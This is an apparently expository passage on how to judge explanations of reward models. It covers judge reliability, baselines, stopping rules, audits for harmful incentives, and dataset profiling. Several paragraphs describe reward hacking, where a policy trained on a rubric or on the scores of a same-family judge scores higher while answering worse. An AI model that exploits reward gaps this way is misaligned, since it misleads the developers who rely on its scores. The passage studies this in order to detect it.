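Real judges can be much less consistent than this. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on the same material and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On another dataset, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent about coherence but not about fluency, so developers need to measure reliability separately for each objective. These values suggest a limit far below 0.9, although alpha isn't exactly the reliability in the formula.

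Developers also have to measure reliability on the same kind of variation as R². If T has a variance of 4 over all responses and e has a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.8. If only a quarter of T's variance lies within prompts, the within-prompt reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

A judge can also be consistent without being right. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With the temperature at zero, one judge gave identical scores every time. A developer who measured reliability that way would calculate a limit of 1, even though the scores could still contain errors that recur every time. Averaging doesn't remove such errors, and using several judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a classifier called Jev and three language model judges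 scored the same material. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

Dividing by the limit helps show whether a list names the right objectives. It doesn't make the summary a better training reward, because the policy would learn from the noisy scores.

### Other reward models and trivial summaries

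An explanation's agreement with reward models can also be compared with the models' agreement with one another. Gaebler and colleagues had five open neural reward models score about 800 responses to harmful requests and compared the rankings with those of their weighted sum of behaviours. For Gemma and Qwen, the sum agreed with the neural models about as closely as they agreed with one another. When desirable behaviours were not allowed negative weights, the rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.91. For GPT-OSS they were only 0.37 to 0.50, or 0.35 to 0.45 without that restriction. Agreement was also lower on the sycophancy, political and job recommendation tasks. The responses to harmful requests ranged from refusals to harmful answers, which probably made agreement easier.

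The researchers didn't fit the sum to any of the five models, so this isn't a fidelity test. They also warn that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, since reward models can share faults such as sycophancy.

For a summary of a particular reward model, a better minimum is how well other reward models agree with that model. Suppose the summary has a correlation of 0.75 with its target, while an unrelated reward model has a correlation of 0.80 with the same target. The summary may describe what reward models generally favour, but it is weak evidence about anything peculiar to the target. Christian and colleagues found an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 between pairs of reward models that ranked the same items. Ignoring ties, two models therefore put an average of (1 + 0.55) / 2, or about 78%, of item pairs in the same order. A summary of one of these models would need to match its ordering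 on clearly more than 78% of pairs of the same items.

Retrained copies of the target would be a stricter comparison. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and the variance of their scores for a given response averaged more than 4. Some of this variance may come from meaningless offsets, so comparing score differences between responses, which the paper also does, is better. Suppose the original and each copy consist of a shared part plus independent random effects of training, and their scores have a correlation of 0.95. The shared part then accounts for 95% of the original's variance, so an explanation with an R² above 0.95 would be capturing some random effects of one training run. Capturing these effects is useful to someone deploying that particular model, but not to someone who only wants to know what can be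 learned from the data.

An explanation has to capture more than a trivial summary does, and trivial summaries can score surprisingly high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* included two baselines that ignored the text of the response. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, a constant prediction matched 60.0% of the human ratings, while the three language model judges matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. On a set of long answers to questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge was significantly better.

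For a reward model, the trivial summary could be length alone, a judge with no rubric, or a list of irrelevant objectives. A sensible report would use whichever does best. If the trivial summary has an R² of 0.45, the summary being tested has 0.72, and the judge's noise limits R² to 0.80, then the tested summary covers 0.27 / 0.35, or 77%, of the available range. The three R² values are more useful than the percentage, because the trivial summary's R² includes variance that the real objectives also explain.

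### When to stop adding objectives

Chen and colleagues recommend an "elbow" rule, like the one statisticians use to choose the number of components in principal component analysis. The developer keeps adding objectives until a new one reduces Obj-Error by less than a chosen threshold or means the same as one already listed. The table shows an invented example, using R² on new data.

| Objectives | R² within prompts | Gain |
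|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.05 gives three objectives, and 0.02 gives four. The curve flattens near an R² of 0.75. If noise in the judge limits R² to 0.80, the list has captured most of what it can. If the limit is 0.95, the search may have missed some objectives, or the reward may depend on something that a weighted sum can't express.

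Obj-Disco considers new candidates in every round, so a small gain can come before a large one. In one of its printed lists, permissiveness (weight 0.08) appears before length (0.27). If the list is in order of discovery, stopping at the first small gain might have left out length. Stopping only after several rounds with small gains would be safer.

Longer lists require more judge calls and are harder to use. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. That is a reasonable maximum for a list someone wants to think about as a whole. Gaebler and colleagues could use 89 criteria because they only needed to adjust a few at a time.

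Developers can also shorten a finished list by removing one objective at a time. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with a five-criterion rubric for deciding whether AI agents had completed tasks such as changing a flight booking. Removing "Request Fulfillment" lowered accuracy from 0.774 to 0.758, removing "Tool Usage" raised it to 0.790, and removing any of the other three changed nothing. The paper concludes that the first criterion drives the rubric's accuracy and the second is mildly redundant. But these figures would fit a test set of 62 attempts, in which case each of the two changes in accuracy amounts to a single verdict. The other three criteria also may not all be removable together, because when two criteria overlap, removing either one alone can leave accuracy unchanged while removing both lowers it.

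### Searching for unwanted incentives

In a safety review, missing a harmful incentive is worse than raising a false alarm, which takes only an editing experiment to check. Recall is therefore the measure that matters, and it should be tested on planted incentives as rare as the ones the reviewer is worried about. R² is little help because a rare objective hardly affects it, and the elbow rule would drop the objectives the reviewer wants to see. It makes more sense to keep every objective from every run, however small its weight, and test each one with edits.

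At Obj-Disco's success rate of 58.8%, the probability that six independent runs would all miss a harmful objective is 0.5%, or 3.7% at the lower end of the rate's 95% confidence interval (42.3%). These figures apply only to incentives about as easy to find as those objectives were. Any number of runs could miss a bias like the one towards triple spaces.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness separately for different kinds of input, which is also useful here. A summary with an R² of 0.9 overall may have 0.3 on harmful requests, and a safety reviewer needs the second figure.

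### Replacing the reward in training

When a summary replaces the reward, overrating bad responses is the damaging error, because the policy will learn to produce them. A correlation over all responses is a poor guide, as Landesberg showed for best-of-n, and even a within-prompt R² isn't decisive. In the benign case described earlier, an R² of 0.5 still preserves √0.5, or 71%, of the gain from selection, but if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, an R² of 0.9 may not be enough. The measures to use are the gain that best-of-n retains and, after training, recovered gain at the same KL divergence.

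*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a rubric's ability to tell good responses from bad ones, which researchers can measure on held-out preferences, and its coverage of everything that matters. It warns that incomplete coverage leads to reward hacking through whatever the rubric doesn't measure. A rubric can predict preferences well on ordinary responses even when its coverage is incomplete.

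Errors in the judge's scores can do similar damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on a rubric and then tested it on physicians' criteria. When scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an independent judge, the model gained 5.5 points on coverage from rubric training and lost 28.1 on the physicians' criteria. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the judge used in training, showed a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of only 8.2. The share of physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after it in three runs. Developers can watch for this by having a judge from another family score the policy's responses throughout training.

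### Describing a dataset

Someone choosing between preference datasets wants to know what each one would teach. Leaving out a rare objective does little harm here. It is worse to name a trait that appeared by chance in one run, or that merely accompanies what people preferred, because a developer may then train on the wrong data. Two measures matter for this use. The first is agreement with new labels from the same dataset, compared with the maximum that label noise allows and with the agreement reached by a judge given no principles. The second is whether repeated runs find the same objectives. Modest agreement is acceptable if the objectives are stable.

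Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco on four datasets and found a different profile for each.

| Dataset | Objectives found |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Factual accuracy, less speculation on sensitive topics, less inappropriate content |
| Reddit summaries | Coherent narrative, concision, conversational tone, emotional context |
| Skywork (maths and logic) | Step-by-step reasoning, clear procedures, complete answers |
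| Stanford Human Preferences | Recommendations of flavours and ingredients, legal and ethical reasoning, empathy |

The same reward model, DeBERTa, supplied the reward in all four cases, so the profiles show what DeBERTa rewards on each dataset's prompts, not what the people who labelled that dataset preferred. Flipping every label in HH-RLHF would leave its profile unchanged as long as the reward model stayed the same. The profiles therefore don't support the suggestion that a developer who wants strong reasoning would choose Skywork and one who wants caution might choose HH-RLHF. To describe the labellers' preferences, a developer would need to train a separate reward model on each dataset and run all of them on the same prompts.
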